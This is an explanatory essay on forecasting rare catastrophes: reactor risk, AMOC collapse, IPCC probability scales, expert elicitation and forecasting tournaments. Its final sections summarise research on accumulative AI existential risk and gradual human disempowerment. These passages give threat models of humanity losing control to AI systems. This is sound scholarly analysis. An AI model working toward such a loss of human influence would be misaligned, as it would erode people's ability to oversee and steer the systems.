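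The US record is the fairest test of the 1975 estimate, since the study covered only US water-cooled reactors then in use. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) object to worldwide rates because calculating them means treating reactors of different designs, sites and decades as interchangeable. Published worldwide estimates range from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, largely because researchers count different accidents and reactors. For the US record alone, Siu and colleagues give a 90% range from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,250. The 1975 estimate lies inside that range, but so does a risk 16 times higher. Decades of operation at about a hundred reactors have not settled how accurate the estimate was, and forecasters studying the Atlantic have less evidence still, because they have only one ocean to observe.

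The worldwide record is more informative about much bolder claims. Officials have put the risk for one type of newer reactor in India at 1 in 10 million per reactor-year. At that rate, the world's reactors should have had about 0.0015 core-damage accidents by 2012, not eight or even three. Raju finds that the record conflicts with the official figure even if safety has improved exponentially over time. Siu and colleagues would object that older reactors are a poor guide to newer ones. But anyone who relies on that objection can't also use the older reactors' record to support the low figure, so the case for the figure rests almost entirely on the calculation.

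The frequency of accidents also doesn't measure their size. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that costly accidents have become less frequent per reactor since the 1970s, but that the largest ones now dominate the losses. Fukushima alone caused nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents in the paper's database.

The study's method has held up better than its estimate of total risk. Lewis and colleagues noted that the study had identified small leaks, human errors, and routine disturbances that force a reactor to shut down as important causes of risk, and complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. Six months later, the accident at Three Mile Island combined all three. The NRC still uses such calculations, often to compare a plant's risk before and after a proposed change. Siu and colleagues explain that the difference between the two estimates is less sensitive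 to many errors than either estimate alone, because both come from the same model.

The same may be true of AMOC forecasts. Holden's model might be wrong about the chance of collapse but still give a reasonable estimate of how much a decade's delay adds to it. That estimate would be unreliable if the model put the threshold in the wrong place, since the risk added by delay depends on how close the threshold is.

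### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC tries to keep the probability of an outcome separate from the quality of the evidence for it. Its authors follow rules that Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors*. The main terms on the likelihood scale are:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
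| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence scale has five non-numerical levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by judging how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. A meteorologist could have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and low confidence that rain is likely in a particular week of 2090. Under the guidance, authors should give probabilities mainly where their confidence is high.

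The two scales help explain an odd change in assessments of the AMOC. In 2013, the IPCC called a collapse this century "very unlikely", meaning a probability of at most 10%. In 2021, it had "medium confidence" that there would be no abrupt collapse before 2100. "Medium" describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability of about 50%. The 2021 statement gave no probability, so planners who had been using 10% as an upper limit had no number to replace it.

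The 2021 assessment also used a category for "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes, whose probability is low or not well known but whose effects could be severe. This lets the assessment include such outcomes even when the evidence can't support a probability estimate. But the name is misleading, since an outcome with an unknown probability need not be improbable. An AMOC collapse could belong in this category either because scientists have shown that it is unlikely or because they can't say how likely it is.

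Readers misinterpret even the probability terms that the IPCC defines. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries to read sentences from IPCC reports and say what probability the terms conveyed. Their answers tended to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, with "very likely" read as less probable and "very unlikely" as more probable. Printing the numerical range next to each term brought their answers closer to the official meaning.

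The severity of the outcome also matters. Harris and Corner (2011) found in *Communicating environmental risks* that people attach a higher probability to the same phrase when it describes a worse outcome. A reader who learns that an AMOC collapse is "very unlikely" may therefore overestimate the risk for two reasons, and may underestimate the chance of the "very likely" weakening that comes first.

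Defining verbal probabilities with numerical ranges prevents misunderstanding, but the categories are still wide. "Very unlikely" covers both a 9% chance and a 0.1% chance. For the same damage, the expected loss is 90 times greater at 9%, which is easily enough to decide whether a flood barrier or a new heating system is worth its cost.

### Ranges that widen with the stakes

A single probability can't show how much evidence supports it. A forecaster might give an outcome a 12% chance after studying thousands of similar cases, or because 12% felt about right. When the evidence doesn't support a single number, the forecaster can use an imprecise probability, which is a range or set of probabilities, such as a 2% to 25% chance that the AMOC will collapse by some date.

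Giving a range of probabilities is more honest than giving a single number, but a range is harder to act on. A policy may be worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is 25% and a waste of money if it is 2%. The wider the range, the more often the best policy depends on which end is right. A range from 0 to 100% is certain to include the true probability but doesn't help anyone choose a policy.

Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021), in *Making Confident Decisions with Model Ensembles*, offer a way to choose how wide a range of probabilities to use. They adapt an approach by the economist and philosopher Brian Hill and illustrate it with insurers who use several hurricane models to set prices. The forecaster prepares several ranges, one inside another. She has little confidence that the narrowest contains the right probability and more confidence in each wider one. The more is at stake in a decision,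 the more confidence it calls for, and so the wider the range the decision-maker uses.

Suppose the narrow range for the probability that the circulation collapses is 5–10% and the wide range is 2–25%. A small town could spend £1 million on a measure that would save £8 million if the circulation collapsed. The stakes are low enough for the town to use the narrow range, and it judges each option by its worst expected cost within that range. The worst expected cost of doing nothing is 10% of £8 million, or £0.8 million. This is less than the £1 million price of the measure, so the measure is not worth buying.

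A national government considers the same kind of measure at a thousand times the size, spending £1 billion to save £8 billion. The ratio is the same, but the government should use the wide range of probabilities because the stakes are higher. Doing nothing could then have an expected cost of £2 billion (25% of £8 billion), so the government should act. An ordinary expected-cost calculation with a single probability would give the same answer in both cases.

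The approach explains the common feeling that a guess is fine for choosing an umbrella but not for building a nuclear plant. In *Climate Change Assessments: Confidence, Probability, and Decision*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017) propose applying it to the IPCC's confidence scale by linking confidence levels to the stakes of a decision. A planner could then use a rating of "medium confidence" to judge which decisions a finding can support.

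If a thousand towns in the example each decide separately, none of them buys the measure, although together they face exactly the government's choice. Deciding whose stakes count and how much confidence each level of stakes demands is partly a political judgement. Judging an option by its worst expected cost is also a choice. It ignores the possibility that 2% is the right figure, in which case the government would spend £1 billion to avoid an expected loss of £160 million.

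The ranges also need a basis, and even the widest may be too narrow if the models used to produce it share errors.

### Can small errors ruin a probability?

*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) challenges most forecasters' hope that a nearly right model gives nearly right probabilities. Laplace imagined a demon that could predict everything because it knew every law of nature and the exact state of the world. The paper adds two apprentices. One knows the right equations but can't measure the starting state exactly. The other has the same limitation, and its equations are also slightly wrong.

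The first apprentice can run the right equations from many possible starting states and get sound probabilities. The second can run just as many and get a similar-looking set of probabilities that is badly misleading. An invented example in the style of theirs uses fish in a pond. Let x be the population as a share of the most the pond can hold. The second apprentice's model and the real pond follow these rules:

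model: next x = 4x(1 − x)

pond: next x = 3.92x(1 − x) + 0.32x²(1 − x)²

Starting from the same population, the model and the real pond never differ by more than 0.005 after one step. If both start at x = 0.3, the model gives 0.994 after three steps and the pond has 0.993. After ten steps, the model gives 0.04 and the pond has 0.35. If the forecaster has measured the starting population very precisely, the model runs will still be close together after they have all drifted away from the real pond, and their narrow spread will make an unreliable forecast look reliable.

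Supporters of this argument call it the hawkmoth effect, after the butterfly effect, in which a tiny change in the starting state alters the outcome. Running a model from many starting states can account for the butterfly effect but not for an error in the equations. Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2015) applied similar reasoning to the United Kingdom's official projections in *An assessment of the foundational assumptions in high-resolution climate projections*. Those projections gave detailed local probabilities for much of the century, and the paper argues that planners should not rely on them as they stand.

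The philosopher Eric Winsberg and his co-authors think the argument proves much less than it seems to. *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments* (Winsberg and Goodwin, 2016) argues that an example in which a small error ruins a forecast does not show that small errors generally do so. The effect depends on the system, the quantity being forecast and how far ahead the forecast goes. *An antidote for hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2019) adds that the theorems about unstable equations do not establish a general hawkmoth effect either.

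The pond example also supports their reply. The model soon fails to predict the population at a given step, but its long-run average of 0.500 is close to the pond's, which is about 0.498. Climate projections usually concern averages over decades, and an error that ruins a forecast of a particular day's weather may barely affect those averages. The models' good record on ocean heat uptake suggests that many of their errors are harmless in this way.

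The reply is less reassuring about tipping points. Near the threshold in Stommel's model, a tiny change in the tube's resistance changes the long-run average completely. A small error in the equations can therefore determine whether the circulation collapses in a model. Frigg and his colleagues have not shown that present AMOC models are this sensitive, and Winsberg is right that showing it requires evidence about the particular system. But the conflicting results from the CMIP6 models, PlaSim-LSG and FAMOUS are such evidence, and they give little reason to trust any one model's probability of collapse.

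### Storylines

Some climate scientists respond by describing what could happen without assigning it a probability. *Storylines* (Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues, 2018) defines a storyline as a physically self-consistent account of past events or of a plausible future. Scientists who use this approach focus on what drives the events and whether each step makes physical sense.

The IPCC's 2021 assessment used a storyline for sea level in which Antarctic ice shelves disintegrate early, ice cliffs collapse and Greenland melts faster than expected. The assessment could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 under very high emissions. Builders of a coastal barrier can test their design against that rise, even though nobody can say how probable the collapse of the cliffs is.

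A storyline for the Atlantic might begin with several winters of unusual winds that stop deep mixing in the Labrador Sea. The surface water freshens, the circulation falls below 10 Sv by 2100 and the decline continues even though emissions have stopped. Northern Europe then has some winters far colder than its buildings were designed for. An energy ministry could work out whether the electricity grid would cope, which crops would fail and how many decades it would take to prepare.

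A storyline can persuade people for the wrong reasons. Each added detail makes it easier to picture but less probable. If a storyline has five steps, each with a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole sequence is only 17%. In experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people often judged a detailed description to be more probable than a simpler one, even though the simpler one had to be true whenever the detailed one was. Whoever chooses the storylines can also steer a decision by leaving out the dull ones or the frightening ones.

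The main drawback of storylines without probabilities is that planners can't rank them or weigh them against cost. A health ministry with one storyline about a pandemic and another about failing harvests has no way to divide its budget between them without quietly assigning probabilities, and it is better to assign them openly. If strengthening a grid would cost £1 billion and save £50 billion in the storyline, the work is worthwhile on expected cost when the storyline has more than a 2% chance of coming true. The storyline provides the estimate of savings, but planners still have to judge whether the chance is above 2%.

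## What does expert judgement add?

A ministry deciding whether a storyline has more than a 2% chance of coming true will probably ask experts. They can allow for things a model leaves out, such as Greenland's meltwater. But many experts are overconfident, and someone who knows a lot about ice sheets may be bad at quantifying her own uncertainty. Structured expert judgement is a fixed procedure for asking experts for probabilities. In its best-known version, analysts test the experts before relying on them.

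### Testing the experts first

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed this version in the 1980s. Each expert answers the questions that matter to the planners, plus ten or more calibration questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which she should think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively.

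The analyst then gives her two scores. The first is for calibration. If her ranges are honest, about 5% of the true answers should fall below her low values, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above. For n questions, the analyst calculates

2n × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

where sₖ is the share of true answers that fell in each of the four intervals and pₖ is the share that should have. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this far off, which the analyst reads from a standard statistical table (chi-squared, with three degrees of freedom). Suppose that one expert answers ten questions and the truth falls five times just below her middle value and five times just above it. She scores 0.55. Another expert's ranges miss six times, three on each side, and he scores 0.002.

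The second score, for informativeness, rewards narrow ranges. Halving the width of an expert's ranges roughly doubles this score. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight. In the example, the second expert would need to be about 300 times as informative as the first to match her weight, so he can't make up for his misses by giving narrow ranges.

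Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies that had used the method, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts were so badly calibrated that a standard test would reject their probabilities. The researchers tested the weights by setting them with about 80% of each study's calibration questions and scoring the results on the rest. The weighted panel scored better than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, and its average calibration score was slightly lower (0.43 compared with 0.54).

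They also checked whether the differences between experts were just luck, by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If they were, only two or three of the 49 real panels should have had a higher average calibration score than 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did.

For a single best estimate, most of the benefit comes from asking experts for ranges rather than only their best guesses. The simple average of the experts' medians typically had 1.46 times the error of the median of an equally weighted pool of their full distributions, and 1.65 times the error of the median of a performance-weighted pool. Weighting by performance therefore reduced the error by only about 12% compared with equal weighting.

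All these tests use calibration questions. Only the result from 42 of the 49 studies comes from questions that weren't used to set the weights, and even those belonged to the same sets as the questions that were. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the results might not extend to the questions the planners care about if the experts' scores depend on something particular to the calibration questions. This matters little when the two kinds of question are similar, as in a study of food poisoning where one calibration question asked how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. For the Atlantic, an analyst might ask about next year's flow past the RAPID moorings. An oceanographer who gives good ranges for that flow knows the instruments and her own limits, but she may know no better than her colleagues where the tipping point is.

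*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* similarly objects that it is hard to calibrate experts on poorly understood events nobody has observed. It adds that even physicists' historical estimates of the speed of light were overconfident.

### Two ways to average

Once the experts have weights wᵢ that add up to 1, the analyst has to combine their answers. The simplest way is to average the probabilities:

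p = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Another is to average the log-odds:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = Σ wᵢ ln[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)]

Suppose three equally weighted experts give a collapse a 1%, 10% and 60% chance. The average probability is 24%, but averaging the log-odds gives 11%. If the first expert lowers her answer from 1% to 0.01%, the average probability falls only to 23%, while averaging the log-odds gives 2.5%.

Averaging experts' probabilities is like picking one expert at random and believing her. If one expert in three puts the risk at 60%, the average is at least 20%, whatever the others say. Averaging log-odds gives extremely confident experts a lot of influence, and a single answer of zero makes the pooled probability zero. This is a serious drawback for an unprecedented event, because it is doubtful that anyone can tell a 0.01% chance from a 1% chance.

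On the other hand, averaging log-odds handles new evidence more consistently. If a discovery multiplies every expert's odds by four, it also multiplies the pooled odds by four. With averaged probabilities, the result depends on whether the update comes before or after pooling. The three experts' average rises to 40% if they update first, but to 55% if the analyst updates the pooled figure. When the two kinds of average differ as much as they do here, a planner should see both, because the gap shows how much the experts disagree.

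Averaging the endpoints of experts' ranges is a common mistake. Cooke and colleagues imagine one expert who is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another who is 90% sure it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging their low and high values gives a range of 5 to 6, which both think is almost certainly wrong. Averaging their probabilities instead keeps both possibilities.

### Twenty-two experts on melting ice

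In 2018, Cooke and his co-authors applied the method to sea level. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, report the answers of 22 experts at two-day workshops in the United States and the United Kingdom. The experts gave ranges for snowfall, surface melt and the flow of ice into the sea, for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica separately. They did this for a world that warms by 2 °C by 2100 and stays there, and for one that warms by 5 °C. Together, their answers imply these contributions to sea level since 2000:

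| Year | 2 °C: median | 2 °C: 90% range | 5 °C: median | 5 °C: 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 26 cm | 3 to 81 cm | 51 cm | 7 to 178 cm |
| 2200 | 72 cm | 5 to 231 cm | 130 cm | 5 to 750 cm |
| 2300 | 120 cm | 0 to 426 cm | 225 cm | 14 to 988 cm |

Seawater also expands as it warms, and mountain glaciers are melting. With these included, the top of the 90% range for sea-level rise by 2100 exceeds 2 metres in the hotter world. Bamber and colleagues recommend that planners consider rises that large. The bottom of the range is low because extra snowfall in Antarctica might offset much of the melting.

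The long upper tail depends partly on whether bad outcomes happen together. Suppose two processes each have a 5% chance of being extreme. If they are independent, both will be extreme 0.25% of the time. If one being extreme raises the other's chance to 50%, both will be extreme 2.5% of the time. The researchers therefore asked the experts directly how likely one process was to be extreme if another was. Including these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

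The panel also offered a judgement that models could not supply. Edwards and colleagues had found a 36% chance that Antarctica would add more than a metre by 2100 under very high emissions if tall ice cliffs collapse, but the geological record could not show whether models should include cliff collapse. In the panel's hotter scenario, West Antarctica has a 17% chance of adding more than 46 cm and East Antarctica a 5% chance. At least one of them must exceed 46 cm for the total to pass a metre, so the chance of that is at most 22%. The experts seem to have treated rapid collapse as plausible but less likely than not. That judgement is more useful to someone designing a sea wall than two incompatible forecasts, though nobody can check it for decades.

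The weights behind these numbers are very sensitive to the choice of calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues had data on 20 experts and 16 calibration questions for this panel, and they recalculated the weights for each of the 560 ways to leave out three questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one case, and for seven of them it ranged from none of the total weight to all of it.

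More research has not made the experts more certain. They gave a wider range than a similar panel had several years earlier, even for a lower level of warming. This may be an improvement if the earlier panel was overconfident.

### Asking for ranges of probability

Elmar Kriegler and colleagues published the best-known survey of experts on climate tipping points in 2009. They asked 43 scientists about major changes in the Atlantic circulation, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest and El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Each scientist could give a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Using the low ends of these ranges, the researchers concluded that the chance of triggering at least one of the five changes was at least 16% if the world warmed by 2 to 4 °C above its 2000 temperature, and at least 56% if it warmed further.

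Scientists have also estimated how much one change would affect the probability of another. They judged that losing the West Antarctic ice sheet would multiply the chance of losing Greenland's by between 1 (no change) and 2, and that losing Greenland's could make a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) up to ten times as likely (Bara, Wunderling and Barfuss, 2026, *A risk assessment framework for interacting tipping elements*).

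Later researchers often needed a single number, so economists who used the survey reduced its ranges to averages, including a 22% chance of triggering an AMOC collapse by 2200 under medium warming. The average alone doesn't show how unsure the scientists were.

### Judgement inside a simulation

Some probabilities that look like the output of a climate model are mostly expert judgement. In *High probability of triggering climate tipping points under current policies*, Deutloff, Held and Lenton (2025) set out to update Kriegler's figures for 16 parts of the climate system. They took minimum, best and maximum estimates of the warming at which each part would tip from a 2022 literature review by David Armstrong McKay and colleagues. They chose to treat these estimates as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and fitted a probability curve to them. They ran a simple climate model 5,000 times, drew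 a threshold for each part from its curve in each run, and counted how often the warming passed it.

| | Kriegler's survey (averages, by 2200) | Deutloff and colleagues (no fixed date) |
|---|---|---|
| AMOC | 22% | 39% |
| Greenland ice sheet | 52% | 93% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 34% | 96% |
| Amazon rainforest | 48% | 44% |

The second column assumes emissions close to current policies and counts a threshold as passed only if the temperature stays above it in the long run. With 5,000 runs, the sampling error of the 39% is only about 0.7 percentage points. But the model doesn't simulate the Atlantic, so the 39% is the chance that warming will exceed a threshold the reviewers estimated from the literature. Deutloff and colleagues call those estimates "somewhat speculative". They link the higher AMOC figure partly to studies in which models seemed too stable, and partly to the warning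 signs that Boers reported in 2021. The disputes over both kinds of evidence therefore also apply to the 39%.

The results also depend on how the reviewers' estimates are converted to probabilities. The review's best estimate of the AMOC's threshold is 4 °C of warming, and its minimum is 1.4 °C. Deutloff and his co-authors assumed a 5% chance that the threshold is below the minimum. Bara's team used the same review but chose a curve that puts this chance at only 0.1%. At 2.8 °C, about the warming expected in 2100 under current policies, a bell curve centred on the best estimate, with Deutloff's 5% below the minimum, gives a 22% chance that the threshold has been passed. The curve from Bara's team gives 4%. The two figures are not rival forecasts, because Bara's team uses its curve to set a yearly chance of collapse that adds up over time. But both teams had to decide what "minimum" meant,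 because the review does not define it.

Bara's team also needed numbers for how the parts of the climate affect one another. The scientists in Kriegler's study had given numerical factors. A 2024 review updated these with newer research but described the strength of each link as "strong", "moderate" or "weak". The team turned the words back into numbers by looking for links that all the sources rated consistently, and acknowledges that this may have introduced errors. Since little is known about how long a collapsed system takes to recover, they assumed that recovery takes ten times as long as the collapse.

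In their model, the AMOC has at most about a 40% chance of collapsing by 2100, even under very high emissions. The links to other systems mostly matter later, when they raise the risk of collapse by 10 to 15 percentage points on average in the hottest scenarios. An AMOC collapse would cool Greenland and help preserve its ice.

Such simulations are a good way to work out what a set of judgements implies, particularly when many judgements interact, but they do not provide independent support for those judgements. Tim Lenton co-authored the 2022 review, the study with 5,000 runs and Holden's study of whether the AMOC is already committed to collapse, so a planner should not count the three as separate opinions.

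### From about 5% to more than 50%

Most expert judgement reaches the public without any formal procedure. In The Irish Times' *Scientists sound alarm as Atlantic current system much more likely to collapse*, Rahmstorf recalled arguing that an AMOC shutdown must be avoided when "we thought the chance … was maybe 5 per cent". After Portmann's study, he said the chance now looked like more than 50%, and he worried that the circulation might pass the point of no return around mid-century.

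Raising the chance of an AMOC shutdown from 5% to 50% means moving from odds of 1 to 19 to even odds, which requires evidence that is 19 times as likely if the AMOC is heading for a shutdown as if it isn't. The tests so far provide much weaker evidence. Passing the Ditlevsens' test for warning signs multiplies the odds by about 1.3 at most, and Portmann's estimate of a large decline conflicts with the smaller one by Bonan and colleagues. If all the evidence since the 5% estimate were four times as likely if the AMOC is heading for a shutdown, the chance would rise to about 17%.

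Rahmstorf has studied the AMOC for 35 years and may have good reasons for a bigger change. He says, for example, that the models omit Greenland's meltwater, so the real decline is probably worse than they project. But he did not break his estimate into steps that others could check, and the quoted figure has no date. His estimate is evidence that a leading researcher has become much more worried, but it can't replace a panel, especially since the 61 experts at the 2026 workshop did not agree that realistic warming can tip the circulation.

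### A tournament on human extinction

Cooke's method assumes that specialists are the best people to ask. The Forecasting Research Institute compared specialists with skilled generalists in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting politics and economics over months or a few years. The other 80 were experts, mostly on artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change or extinction risk in general.

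The participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams with people from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers offered rewards for accuracy on questions that would soon have answers, and for persuasive explanations.

| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |
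| Humans go extinct, from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Humans go extinct because of AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The expert figure in the last row comes from specialists in AI. Averaging the experts' and superforecasters' probabilities for AI gives 1.7%, and averaging their log-odds gives 1.1%, but neither figure represents either group's view. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between the groups. The experts were not a random sample of their fields, and some had chosen to work on extinction because they already thought it likely. The superforecasters had earned their reputations on questions where assuming that little will change is often a good strategy.

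In 2025, the institute scored 38 of the short-run questions. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the more accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried about extinction. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. An AI did reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

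Three years were unlikely to settle the argument. If the risk of extinction were spread evenly up to 2100, a forecaster who puts it at 6% would expect a 0.24% chance in the first three years, and one who puts it at 1% would expect 0.04%, so three years without extinction are almost equally likely on both views.

The mathematics result does favour the experts, by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly four to one. But it is evidence about the speed of AI progress, and much weaker evidence about extinction, because someone can expect fast progress and still think people will keep AI under control.

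### Forecasts that had 25 years to come true

A few long-range forecasts are old enough to score. Philip Tetlock, who also worked on the tournament, and three colleagues scored forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997, covering the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions were about things that rarely change, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders run, so they were easier to forecast than most political questions.

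The specialists beat the generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on the subjects where expertise gave no advantage in short-range forecasts.

Tetlock's results give some support to Cooke's idea of choosing experts by their answers to questions that can be checked soon. If oceanographers can predict the strength of the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) five years ahead better than an educated outsider, their advantage may last for a while; if they can't, there is little reason to prefer their estimates for 2100. But Tetlock's forecasters could draw on decades of history from many countries, some of which had built nuclear weapons or changed their borders, while oceanographers have no such set of past cases.

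## Which AI harms could build up slowly, and what resembles them?

Forecasters of slow AI harms have no past cases to draw on either, and they don't agree on what they are forecasting. Oceanographers disagree about whether a collapsed Atlantic circulation means a flow of 3 or 6 sverdrups, but they all measure the same quantity. AI researchers first have to define what would decline and how far it would have to fall.

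### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by an AI far more capable than people. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

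Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and constant surveillance has taught people to censor themselves. A cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, people distrust official information, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A society less weakened by these earlier problems might have recovered from the same attack. Like other storylines, this one has no probability assigned to it.

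### How people could lose influence without a crisis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow harm that no single event has to trigger. It could happen while the economy grew and every AI system did what its owner asked.

They argue that institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and institutions can't function without people's work, money and cooperation. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI can do the work better or more cheaply, institutions need people less, and deliberate steering weakens too, because a strike, for example, has little force against an employer who can manage without the strikers.

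Kulveit and colleagues apply this argument to the economy, culture and the state, and suggest what to measure in each:

| | Why it depends on people now | How AI could weaken the dependence | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and consumers' spending makes up about 70% | Firms replace workers, who then have less to spend | Labour's share of GDP, AI's share as a separate item, unsupervised spending by AI |
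| Culture | People create and spread ideas, and ideas that ruin a community tend to disappear with it | AI systems create, select and spread more of the content, partly for each other | Share of popular content that people make, number of close relationships with AI |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials, and soldiers who can refuse orders | AI profits supply the taxes, and AI takes over administration and security | AI's role in courts, lawmaking and policing; complexity of laws |

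These harms can build up without anyone planning them. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments fear falling behind their rivals. Expectations can speed this up. If students and employers think AI will soon take over a skill, they stop investing in the skill, and the resulting shortage makes automation more necessary.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to protect people from changes in the economy could just move the problem from the economy to the state. Suppose AI replaces most paid work and the government taxes AI profits to support households. People still have an income, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Companies can also use their profits to influence laws and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and so make further automation easier.

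Roe and Baker's feedback formula, 1/(1 − f), gives a rough idea of how much these links could amplify an initial loss of influence. If each unit of lost influence causes a further f units, the total loss is twice the initial one at f = 0.5 and ten times at f = 0.9. If f is 1 or more, the loss keeps growing until something outside the formula stops it.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team count only the feedbacks that make matters worse. People who are losing jobs or rights usually organise to resist the loss, so Jedlička expects conflict that could slow, redirect or reverse the trend. In the formula, a backlash that lowered f from 0.9 to 0.5 would reduce the total loss by four-fifths.

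The objection is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss attempts at correction and explain why they might fail. But neither they nor Jedlička has measurements showing whether the pressure to automate is stronger than the resistance to it. Jedlička also doesn't assume that resistance would calm things down. Fear of an upheaval can cause one, just as a rumour can start a run on a solvent bank.

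### Commitment and catastrophe

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less say over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Whether relative disempowerment is a catastrophe depends on the definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a harm as catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and as existential when humanity can never recover its full potential. Under this definition, a comfortable but permanently powerless humanity could count as an existential catastrophe, while a forecaster who counts deaths would not register one. Two forecasts of "AI catastrophe" can therefore differ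 greatly even if the forecasters expect the same future.

Commitment is even harder to define. Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds to later research, and Kulveit and colleagues list them among the open questions. One possible test is whether people could take a task back from AI if most of them wanted to. They might fail because nobody still had the skills, because the government could safely ignore them, or because their country couldn't compete without AI. This test resembles the ocean modellers' method of removing the disturbance and letting the simulation continue.

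A tax office could test for lost skills by switching off its AI systems for a week and recording what its staff can no longer do. Nobody can run this test on a whole society, and it would not reveal a loss of political power.

The measures in the table don't show when commitment happens either. A fall in labour's share of GDP from 60% to 50% would show that people were earning a smaller part of what the economy produces, but not whether they could win back the lost share. Some of the measures, such as the complexity of laws, can also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

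### Industrialisation and wages

Industrialisation is the obvious parallel for the economic part of the argument. Competition spread machines through one industry after another without a central plan, and many workers lost their trades. Yet people found other work, and labour's share of US GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that this happened because each machine took over a narrow task, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people the more complex ones. AI might eventually do nearly all mental work, including the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. If so, the history of industrialisation offers little evidence about what would happen at that stage.

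Rising wages would not rule out such an ending. Imagine a product that requires ten equally long tasks. If machines do a share a of the tasks at almost no cost, the same workers can concentrate on the rest, and each worker's output rises by a factor of

1/(1 − a)

When machines do nine of ten tasks, each worker produces ten times as much, and wages could rise too. But once machines can do the tenth task, an employer has no reason to pay more for an hour of human work than for the machine time that would replace it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar path, where wages grow and then collapse even before automation is complete. A century of rising wages fits both this path and one where people always keep some valuable tasks.

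People might still live on income from shares or land, but Kulveit and colleagues cite a discouraging precedent. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but lost power to entrepreneurs.

### States that live on resource revenue

The closest analogue for the political part of the argument is the rentier state, which gets much of its income from oil or other resources instead of its citizens' taxes. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people who pay little tax participate less in politics, and the government can use its revenue to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A state funded by AI profits would also depend less on its citizens' taxes.

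However, the comparison with oil could understate the danger, because even the richest rentier state needs human officials and soldiers, whereas AI might replace many of them. It could also overstate the danger, because the effect of oil money depends partly on the institutions a country already has. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it remains one. But Norwegians still pay taxes and do most of the country's work, so their example shows only that a democracy can survive a large new source of revenue, not what happens when the state stops needing its citizens.

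### Four precedents for AI catastrophes

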